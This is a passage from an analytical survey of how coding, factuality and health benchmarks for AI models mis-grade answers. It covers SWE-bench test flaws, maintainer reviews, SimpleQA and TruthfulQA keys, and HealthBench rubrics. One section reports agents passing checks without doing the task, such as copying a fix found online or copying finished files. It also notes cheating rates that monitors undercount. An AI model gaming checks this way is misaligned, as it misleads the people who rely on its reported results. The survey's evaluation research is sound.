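Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated the effect of narrow tests across the whole benchmark. They gave two model graders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the description and tests for each task and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task was flagged when both graders answered no. On tasks that earlier evidence had classified, this method caught 89% of those with narrow tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The 30 best systems on the public leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others.

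Flagged tasks might simply be hard, so Aggarwal and Hu also changed the tests. In one flagged task, a form in the web framework Django crashes when someone enters a very large year. Resolving the issue only requires stopping the crash, but the test also requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen requirements like this one and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% passed the looser tests.

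Loosening any test will let some bad patches through. To see how many, Aggarwal and Hu made the same model loosen tests on tasks that neither grader had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of the few they inspected had missed a case that the original test was right to check, so they treat their corrected scores as upper limits. Counting every newly passing patch as correct would give each of the top 30 systems 33 to 60 more solved tasks, or about 7 to 12 percentage points, and change the rank of 28 of them.

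Other researchers have looked for wrong patches among those that passed. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined 251 passing patches from an early GPT-4 system and found some that changed irrelevant files and others that handled only part of the problem. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), the share of incorrect patches was 12.75% in that study and 7.8% in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), a later study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified.

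*SWE-ABS* (2026) produced a higher figure by making the tests stricter. It adds tests for code that the original tests never run, then generates plausible but wrong patches and adds more tests to catch them. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or 19.8%. But according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the researchers had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests were tied to details of the original fix and could reject correct patches. Any such tests that the researchers missed would make the 19.8% too high.

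Both kinds of correction to SWE-bench change the ranking of systems, whereas repairs to Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same. SWE-ABS changed the rank of all 30 top systems. When systems have similar scores, different results on a few tasks are enough to reorder them.

### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in 2025. The new benchmark has 1,865 problems, 731 of them public, from 41 codebases, and its reference fixes average 107 lines across four files. According to the paper *SWE-Bench Pro*, professional engineers reviewed every problem, clarified the descriptions, removed ambiguous tests and confirmed that each problem was solvable. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

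In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Two reviews of those 286 followed.

In the first review, AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which often resolves an apparent ambiguity. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decisions, judging 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) broken. In the second review, five experienced engineers examined each task, forming a view from the description, tests and original fix before looking at the automated analysis. Disagreements went to further review. The second review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

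OpenAI reports that the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agent review in 74% of the fault categories that the agents had assigned. That figure measures agreement on what was wrong with a task, not on whether it was broken. The totals imply that between 163 and 200 of the 286 flagged tasks are in both the 200 and the 249. Counting tasks in neither group as agreement too, the two reviews gave the same verdict on between 57% and 83% of the flagged tasks.

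OpenAI sorts the faults into four kinds:

| Fault | Likely effect on a model's mark |
|---|---|
| Tests enforce details that the description leaves open | Correct patches fail |
| The description omits requirements that the tests check | Correct patches fail |
| Tests barely check the requested feature | Incomplete patches pass |
| The description is misleading or contradicts the tests | Patches that follow it fail |

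In one case of the last kind, the description shows a line of text with one leading space, but the tests expect two, so a model that follows the description exactly gets no credit.

The reviews differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Both figures could be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and models seldom fail tasks with lenient tests. The LessWrong audit instead sampled 100 tasks at random and found that lenient tests were the most common problem, although it relied heavily on Claude's reading of the tests.

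The 80.3% score is suspicious. A model that passed every sound task and every task with lenient tests, and nothing else, would score about 75% by the engineers' count and about 77% by the agent review's. A model at 80.3% must also have met some requirements that its instructions omitted or contradicted. It may have guessed well or followed the project's conventions, but it may also have seen the answer. Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models copied the fix from the project's stored history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

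Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, measured both error rates. It collected patches from ten model configurations for 30 randomly chosen tasks and had a model grader decide which ones worked. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a model that solved 90% of the tasks would score about 69%. For DeepSWE, Datacurve reported rates of 1.1% and 0.3%, respectively. Datacurve has an obvious interest in the comparison, and its model grader may miss the same errors as the models that wrote the patches. Still, DeepSWE's design addresses the main fault, since its tasks are newly written and, according to Epoch AI, its tests check observable behaviour instead of a specific implementation.

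In February 2026, Scale AI removed some outdated or unintended tests from its benchmark, including tests that passed only in the year 2025, according to its *SWE-Bench Pro* repository. On 22 September it released SWE-Bench Pro V2, a "validated" public set of 642 tasks, according to Morph's *SWE-Bench Pro* page, which tracks scores. That is 89 fewer than the original 731. If all 642 come from the original set, Scale AI must have repaired or kept more than half of the tasks that OpenAI judged broken.

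### Patches that maintainers would merge

Software projects require more of a patch than passing tests. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads each pull request and decides whether to merge it into the code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has run two studies comparing test results with this kind of review.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to resolve each issue. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests, one per issue, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the review provides little evidence about passing patches. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation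 and three had formatting faults, but only one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four.

The second study is much stronger. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Nearly all of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They did not know which patches came from AI, though they may sometimes have guessed. METR asked them to overlook missing tests because nobody had told the models to write any.

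The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though a maintainer had already accepted each one in the past. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower on average under maintainer review than under the tests, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

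The adjustment is less certain than METR's published margins suggest, because they leave out the sampling error on the 68%. With only 47 human patches, that error is about 13 points either way, so the adjusted score of 50% could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR also counted every patch that failed the tests as unfit to merge. In a small check of 27 issues, it found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch, but it hadn't chosen the issues at random, and Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that such patches are more common. If maintainers accepted half of the patches that Aggarwal and Hu rescued, the typical system would gain four or five points, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

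Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the reported problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some fixed the problem but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons varied by model. Maintainers accepted patches from Claude 4 Opus only slightly more often than those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Claude 4 Opus's failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than Anthropic's models of the time.

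Only some of these objections bear on whether the tests wrongly passed a patch. If a maintainer finds that a passing patch leaves the bug in place or breaks another feature, the tests missed a fault in the program. An objection to style applies a different standard, much like an expert's preference between two pieces of office work. It concerns things that users of the software may never notice, although the next developer to edit the code probably will.

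Even on questions of fact, a maintainer's verdict isn't always better than the tests. The maintainers in METR's study knew the projects well, but they were reading old code without the automated checks they normally use. A program that runs the patch can catch a crash that a reader overlooks. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches, so a single rejection is weak evidence that a patch doesn't work. They rated about 85% of those human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to a merge.

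So the tests are closer to measuring whether a patch fixes the bug, and maintainers' reviews are closer to measuring whether a project could use it without more work. A developer who quotes a SWE-bench score as the share of real issues a model can resolve is using evidence that patches fix bugs to claim that projects could use them as they are. But METR's agents had only one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise a rejected patch. METR does not claim that the models could not meet the maintainers' standards.

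The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and models have improved greatly since. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) applies a similar standard to more recent models. Cognition, which made the benchmark and sells the coding agent Devin, had open-source maintainers write criteria for what they would merge. A patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and other patches get a weighted score. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra had 42.8%. These percentages don't measure how many patches maintainers would merge, and the tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench, so the scores can't show whether the gap METR found has closed.

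### Passing without doing the task

Some models pass a check without solving the task themselves. In several runs of METR's first study, the agent found the human developer's fix online, and METR excluded those runs. Loose checks make this easier. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes a task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, where the model must recover lost changes to a website and merge them back. The tests check only the final contents of the files, and a folder the model can read contains copies of the finished files. A model could copy those files without recovering or merging anything.

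METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found cheating in at least 16% of the successful runs on tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. If 16% of a model's passes came from cheating, a score of 50% would drop to 42% without them. The rate may be quite different on SWE-bench. Counts that rely on automated monitoring are also likely to be too low. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests and treats the results as lower limits because the monitor may miss some cases.

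## SimpleQA and TruthfulQA: factual answers graded by a language model

Evaluators grade a factual answer by comparing it with text that people have already written, because a program can't check whether a sentence is true by running it, as it can check whether a code patch works. TruthfulQA, a benchmark from 2021, uses this method to test whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, uses it to test whether a model can recall obscure facts and declines to answer when it can't. Both use a language model as the grader, because a true answer can take too many forms for a text-matching program to recognize.

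### TruthfulQA's lists of answers

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) count a claim as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world. A claim that holds only within a belief system, such as "Libras have friendly personalities", counts as false. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. When they asked the largest version of GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, it replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

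Each TruthfulQA question has a list of true answers and a list of false ones. For "Where is Walt Disney's body?", the true answers include that it was cremated and that it is in a named cemetery, in Glendale, or simply in the US. Lin and colleagues took the true answers from Wikipedia or another source and added common variations. For the false answers, they also searched the web for misconceptions and conspiracy theories, such as the claim that Disney's body is frozen.

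For the main results, Lin and colleagues marked the answers themselves, without knowing which model had written them. They gave each answer one of 13 labels, each with a fixed truth score. "Mostly true" is worth 0.9 and "mixed true/false" 0.1, and an answer counts as truthful if it scores at least 0.5. About 80% of the answers closely matched an entry on one of the lists, so those marks depended largely on the lists. Another 19% were tautologies, contradictions or nonsense. The evaluators looked for new evidence only for the remaining 1% or so.

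Marking by hand is slow, so Lin and colleagues also trained a small version of GPT-3, called GPT-judge, to do it. They used about 6,900 entries from the lists and 15,500 model answers, each with a human verdict of true or false. When grading, GPT-judge is given only the question and the answer, not the key, so it has to rely on what it learned from the lists in training.

TruthfulQA tested GPT-judge on four families of models, each time excluding that family from its training data. For the largest model in each family, GPT-judge agreed with the human marks on 91–96% of the answers. Agreement fell to 80% when a prompt made GPT-3 write long, blog-style answers. It was 89.5% on answers written by a person, but 94% of those answers were true, so a grader that passed every answer would have agreed with the human marks more often. GPT-judge tended to fail long or qualified answers, which today's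 chatbots often write. One answer it failed correctly explained why astronauts float although there is gravity on the International Space Station.

The lists are also open to dispute. An outside researcher chose between a true and a false entry for 100 questions and disagreed with the key on seven. Some of these were the researcher's own mistakes, and Lin and colleagues estimate that people who had read the instructions would disagree with their marks on 2–6% of the questions. Some marks have also become less accurate over time. Their marking guide labels the answer "In the UK, it is illegal to hit your children" as mostly untrue. Scotland had already banned the practice in 2020, but Wales did so in 2022, after they wrote the label, so the answer is now closer to true.

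*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) counts TruthfulQA among the tests that modern models have saturated, with scores too high to separate the leading models. The lists are public, so models may have trained on them. A model could also learn to reject the popular belief and give the dull answer, which is nearly always right on this test. A high score shows that a model avoids these particular misconceptions, but Lin and colleagues warned that it doesn't show the model will be truthful in a specialised field.

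### How OpenAI built SimpleQA's key

SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how human "AI trainers" wrote them. One trainer wrote a question and its answer and linked to a web page that supported the answer. The trainer could keep the question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models was wrong. Another trainer then answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers differed, if the second trainer thought the answer was disputable or might change, or if the trainers' sources all came from one website.

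To estimate how many errors remained in the benchmark, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions. They then read all 56 answers that the model grader failed. The grader had made a mistake in 15 cases, and in 13 others the trainer had given an incomplete answer or misread a source. The remaining 28 failures came from a problem with the question or key, so Wei and colleagues put the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. For one of these questions, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Another asked when an exhibition had shown John Lennon's painted Rolls-Royce, but the exhibition had shown the car in both 2014 and 2015.

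This method misses any error that all three trainers make, and they often read the same pages. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

A SimpleQA mark depends on four steps. Someone publishes a claim, two trainers find it and agree on it, OpenAI stores their answer as the key, and a model grader checks only whether a reply agrees with the key. The mark reflects the truth only if every step is correct.

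Two trainers can agree on a wrong answer if their sources repeat the same error. For example, *HalluLens* (2025), a paper about another factuality benchmark, states that language models generated SimpleQA's questions, although Wei and colleagues report that people wrote them. If a quiz asked who wrote SimpleQA's questions and both trainers relied on pages repeating the *HalluLens* account, they would agree on the wrong answer, and the grader would fail every model that answered correctly.

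### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

Haas and colleagues at Google cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions. They made most of the cuts for reasons other than errors, such as having too many similar questions (119 of the originals asked when Colombian municipalities were founded). Once 1,218 questions remained, they used the original links and models with web search to look for conflicting sources. They removed 145 of these questions (12%) because the wording was ambiguous or the sources disagreed, and corrected some of the other answer keys.

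That is four times OpenAI's estimate of 3%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. When Haas and colleagues chose which of several similar questions to keep, they preferred ones that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this tends to collect questions with faulty answer keys. But the 145 questions alone are 3.4% of the original 4,326, and there may be more faults among the 3,108 questions they had already dropped, so the original error rate was probably somewhat above 3%.

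As on MMLU, such errors matter most when scores are high. The best models scored only around 40% in 2024, but Haas and colleagues found that models answer nearly all of the cleaned-up questions correctly when they can search the web.

### How the model grader compares an answer with the key

SimpleQA's grader is a ChatGPT model that receives the question, the answer key and the tested model's answer. It also receives about a page and a half of instructions that define three verdicts and give examples of each. It replies with a single letter for "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". The procedure does not have it look up the fact.

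One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The key is Wout Weghorst.

| Answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weghorst, with the minutes of his goals | correct | contains the key and doesn't contradict it |
| Virgil van Dijk | incorrect | contradicts the key |
| Weghorst, and perhaps van Dijk too | incorrect | contradicts the key, though with a hedge |
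| "I don't know" | not attempted | neither gives the key nor contradicts it |

An answer that named Weghorst but gave the wrong minutes should also pass, because the key doesn't include the minutes. The instructions for SimpleQA Verified explicitly tell the grader to ignore anything beyond the direct answer, unless it contradicts the key. A mark of "correct" therefore covers only one fact in the reply.

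Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 for each verdict, and disagreed with the grader on two. In the exercise with the third trainer, the grader wrongly failed 15 of 959 answers that matched the key, or 1.6%, assuming that the 944 it passed all matched. Both figures are low, but they measure only how well the grader applies the key.

### Hard cases for the grader

Haas and colleagues looked for hard cases by running the grader ten times on each reply, with a setting that makes its output more random, and reading the replies whose grades varied most. This method does not catch mistakes that the grader makes every time.

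The original grading instructions are inconsistent about numbers that are nearly right. They require a number to match the key to the last significant figure, but one of their examples accepts a height of 1.75 metres when the key is 1.73. SimpleQA Verified instead adds an acceptable range to each numerical key. For a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, the key is 8,282 and the range is 8,199 to 8,365. A model that answered 8,333 failed under the old rule and passes under the new one. The switch to ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

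The ranges make the grading more consistent, but with them some false answers also count as correct. One question asks for the *exact* number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and an answer that is 100,000 too high now passes, though that may be close enough for visitor numbers.

Hedged answers are harder to sort. One example in the instructions asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, and the reply lists three pairs of names, one of them right, without choosing one. The original grader should mark this incorrect, and the revised one should mark it not attempted. Neither grade earns credit, but the difference matters if wrong answers carry a penalty.

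Facts that change would be even harder, so the question writers avoided them. For example, they could not ask who a television character's partner is without naming the season. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) also limits its recall questions to facts that are static or tied to a date. This keeps the answer key from going out of date, but it leaves out a common kind of error. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test in which the British fact-checking charity put 22 questions to leading chatbots and marked the replies by hand. Many replies were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Some also gave one answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between its four nations.

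### Scoring "I don't know"

TruthfulQA gives full marks for truthfulness to "I have no comment", since it asserts nothing false. A model that always said this would get a perfect truthfulness score, so Lin and colleagues also measured whether answers were informative. GPT-3's best result came with a prompt that told it to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. It was truthful on 58% of the questions, but both truthful and informative on 21%. UnifiedQA 60M, a tiny model, was also truthful on 58%, but both truthful and informative on 8%. The person they tested was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%.

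Most benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this encourages models to bluff. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, even a wild guess has a better expected score than "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions would gain about ten points by guessing, while making about 90 false statements, and would gain nothing by declining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

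They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The paper gives the penalty as 2 in this case, but its formula gives 3. A model that is 60% confident should decline, because its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. A model that is 90% confident should answer, because its expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6.

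The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which differs between users, so no benchmark can set one that suits everyone. Kalai and colleagues accept that the choice is somewhat arbitrary but want it stated in the instructions, so that every model is graded by the same known rule. Penalizing wrong answers also makes less sense for some tasks. Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out when it launched a benchmark of this kind that an attempt that might not work can still be useful in coding, whereas a made-up fact is not useful.

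SimpleQA's headline number, the F-score, is a compromise. It is the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of all questions that the model got right, and the share that it got right among those it attempted. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n questions not attempted,

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score rewards guessing, but the threshold is lower than the 50% confidence they give. An extra attempt with probability p of being right adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever p is more than half the current F-score. Claude Opus 4 had an F-score of 28.3% on SimpleQA Verified, so it would have gained from any guess with more than about a 14% chance of being right.

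The table shows how much the scoring rule matters. The last column is calculated from the published results by subtracting one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%.

| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Not attempted (%) | F-score | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 52.3 | 7.2 |
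| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 59.5 | 0.7 | 39.9 | −19.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | 24.6 | −5.8 |

GPT-4.1 got twice as many questions right as Claude Opus 4, but it scores far lower once wrong answers count against it. The last column only roughly shows how the models would do under such a rule, because they might have declined to answer more often if they had known about the penalty.

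### A leaderboard that penalises wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A software agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The tested model is told to answer only if it is confident. A model grader then sorts the replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. If the key is 24.8, for example, an answer of 25 is partially correct. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.

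When the test came out in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. GPT-5 answered 81% of the remaining questions incorrectly instead of declining or giving a partial answer, so it was wrong on about 49% of all the questions and scored about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had a slightly lower accuracy of 36% but was wrong on only about 31% of the questions, and it had the highest score, 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36.

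The most accurate model is not always the best at avoiding wrong answers. On one later version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, with 57%. Grok 4.20 had the lowest share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, at 17%.

On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy (79%) and the main score (67). The gap between the two means that it answers about 12% of the questions wrong, which is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon gives a wrong answer on only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right, the lowest rate of any model. Its score is at most 64, so its accuracy can't be much above 65%.

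Which of the two is more reliable depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized, which is a judgment about how bad errors are. Suppose Carbon's accuracy is 60%, which would make it wrong on 1.6% of the questions. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, it would score about 58, well behind Fable 5.2. But if the penalty were three points, as it is with a threshold of 75%, Carbon would score about 55 and Fable 5.2 about 43.

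Combining these measures can also lower a model's overall score when it answers one more question correctly. According to Raschka, the company's overall index of model ability gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10%. It gives 5% to a measure that falls as wrong answers make up a larger share of the questions the model didn't get right. Suppose a model gets 79% right and 12% wrong and declines 9%. If it correctly answers one more question in a hundred instead of declining, its accuracy rises by a point, but wrong answers rise from 57% to 60% of the questions it didn't get right. If the weights apply directly to these percentages, the model gains 0.10 points from the first measure and loses 0.14 from the second.

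### When the published source is wrong

All these tests depend on their sources being correct, and even official sources contain errors. The EU corrects mistakes in its laws by publishing a corrigendum, a notice of what the text should have been, but the original stays online. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) wrote 59 questions whose answers differ between the original and corrected texts and put them to five models without giving them any documents. The models committed to neither version in 168 of the 295 replies. Of the other 127, 57 (45%) gave the uncorrected version. For example, all five models answered that a certain test for food packaging is not mandatory, as the original text implies, but the corrected text makes it mandatory.

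A benchmark built like SimpleQA could include such an error in its answer key. Two trainers who found the original text would agree on the wrong answer, and the grader would mark the legally correct one wrong. Requiring two different websites might not help, because the errors spread. Gracia found at least 124 of them copied on the web, nearly all on sites outside the EU's own. *The FACTS Leaderboard* deliberately relies on one source, Wikipedia, to support every answer in its recall test. This is reasonable for testing what a model remembers from training, but "correct" then means that the answer matches Wikipedia.

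Agreement between the models was not reliable either. All five models gave the same version on nine of Gracia's questions, but on three of those they gave the uncorrected version.

The 45% figure has a margin of uncertainty from 31% to 60% and is close to what random choice between the two versions would produce, so it doesn't show that models prefer the errors. Most of the uncorrected answers (41 of 57) concerned the scope of a law, where it is most debatable whether the correction matters. The rate for other corrections was 32%. An AI model, Claude, wrote the questions and judged the replies, and a law student checked only a few examples. Gracia co-founded a company that develops knowledge tools for businesses, and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

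Gracia then showed the models both passages and asked which one applies. Without labels, they picked the corrected text 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each passage carried its date and a label marking it as the original or the corrigendum, the four larger models picked the corrected text at least 99% of the time. SimpleQA's grader sees the key without a date, source or label of this kind.

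## HealthBench: answers scored against physicians' criteria

HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in May 2025, uses a rubric instead of an answer key. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation, and a model grades each reply by which criteria it meets. An answer key works for SimpleQA because each question asks for one short fact, but patients' questions are seldom like that. A good reply may have to give several facts, ask about a symptom and tell the person to go to hospital, and two equally good replies can have few words in common.

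### From conversation to score

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message that the tested model must answer. According to *Medmarks* (2026), which includes HealthBench in a larger collection of medical tests, a language-model pipeline generated most of the conversations. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries then wrote the criteria for scoring the answers.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese benchmark, counts 48,562 criteria in HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion adds up to 10 points for something a reply should do or subtracts up to 10 for something it should avoid. The documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version for the Inspect software, gives the example of a 45-year-old woman with diabetes who is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles. A reply earns 7 points for safety monitoring instructions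 and 6 for addressing her fear, and loses 8 for making up clinical information.

OpenAI's grader is GPT-4.1. It receives the conversation, the reply and a single criterion, and decides whether the reply meets it. A full run takes nearly 50,000 such verdicts for each tested model. The score for one reply is

score = points earned / total positive points available

Suppose a man writes that he has crushing chest pain. A reply earns 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance and 5 for explaining what to do until it arrives, and loses 8 for recommending an unsafe dose of a drug. A reply that tells him to call an ambulance and recommends the unsafe dose, but doesn't explain what to do while he waits, scores (10 − 8) / (10 + 5) = 2/15, or about 0.13.

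| Criteria the reply meets | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| +10 and +5 | 15 | 1.00 |
| +10 | 10 | 0.67 |
| +10, +5 and −8 | 7 | 0.47 |
| +10 and −8 | 2 | 0.13 |
| none | 0 | 0 |
| −8 | −8 | −0.53 |

The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, with a negative average reported as zero. An average of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of the replies were right, or that any particular reply was safe. In the table, a thorough reply with a dangerous dose scores 0.47, and a harmless but incomplete reply to another patient could score the same. *ClinConsensus* uses 30 criteria for each case and gives no credit to a reply that meets too few of them. This minimum penalises thin replies but does little to penalise a thorough reply that contains one dangerous sentence.

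Many of the points have little to do with truth. By Inspect Evals' count, 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy, and the rest concern awareness of context, communication and following instructions. Some of the accuracy and completeness criteria concern advice to see a doctor. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied only HealthBench's accuracy and completeness criteria to about 3,460 of Google's AI search summaries. When it removed the criteria about seeking care, which it found by keyword, 247 summaries (7%) had no criteria left.

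### How often physicians agree

To check the grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Most cases had two physicians, so if each case has one right verdict, the physicians' average accuracy can't be much above 89%. The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time. At that rate, two physicians would agree by chance on about 65% of cases, which puts kappa a little under 0.4.

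OpenAI reported that physicians agreed with each other 55–75% of the time, and with GPT-4.1 at about the same rates. This range must come from a different calculation, since the physicians were unanimous on 77.5% of all cases. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro F1, a measure that gives equal weight to how well a grader identifies "met" and "not met". A grader that always answered "met" would match 77% of the physicians' verdicts but score only about 0.44 on this measure. GPT-4.1 therefore distinguishes good replies from bad ones to some extent, and it is about as good a substitute for a physician as another physician is.

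Raw accuracy is easier to misread. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models and two cheaper classifiers with the majority verdict of HealthBench's physicians. The five graders agreed with the majority on 70–80% of a sample. If "met" was as common in that sample as in the full set, a grader that marked everything "met" would have agreed about as often.

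In Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis, 81.8% of the variance in physicians' verdicts is specific to the case, while differences between criteria account for 15.8% and differences between physicians for 2.4%. Physicians therefore do not disagree mainly because some are stricter than others. Removing the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual pass rates lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

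Missing information matters more. The odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medicine was uncertain. If someone asks about a headache without giving their age, one physician may want the reply to ask for it while another is content with general advice. Fuller conversations might reduce disagreement, though missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of its variation. OpenAI's researchers also point to differences in specialty, risk tolerance and communication style, and regard some disagreement as inherent in the task.

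### What the consensus subset changes

A criterion written by one physician may reflect that physician's habits, so OpenAI also defined 34 general criteria for critical behaviour, such as directing people to emergency care, and had several physicians confirm which ones applied to each conversation. HealthBench Consensus scores 3,671 conversations using only these criteria.

The physicians' 60,896 verdicts all concern these 34 criteria, which several doctors had agreed on. Even so, two doctors who read the same reply often disagreed about whether it met a criterion. Agreement could be lower on the other criteria, which are the great majority (85% of those in *Does the Citation Matter?*).

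Scores depend heavily on which subset is used. Seven models that OpenAI tested in 2025 scored between 32% and 60% on the full benchmark and between 83% and 93% on Consensus. On HealthBench Hard, 1,000 conversations that OpenAI selected for difficulty, the same models scored between 0% and 32%. A developer could therefore truthfully report a high or low score for the same model, depending on which subset it quoted. The high Consensus scores show that these models usually did the basic things several doctors expected, but they leave little room to distinguish one good model from another.

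### What a rubric rewards

OpenAI claimed in its launch announcement that its models "already outperform experts in writing responses" to HealthBench's examples (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). Physicians scored 0.13 when they wrote replies without AI, 0.31 with help from September 2024 models, and 0.48 with help from April 2025 models. The April 2025 models alone scored 0.49.

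The physicians' 0.13 is hard to interpret as a measure of medical knowledge, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model than any of those, scored 0.16 on the full benchmark. The doctors more plausibly scored low because they write briefly. A three-sentence reply, even if correct, can't meet most of 11 criteria, while a chatbot's exhaustive answer will meet many of them. The low score is good evidence that the doctors' replies lacked things listed in the rubrics, but it doesn't measure whether patients would have been worse off with the shorter replies.

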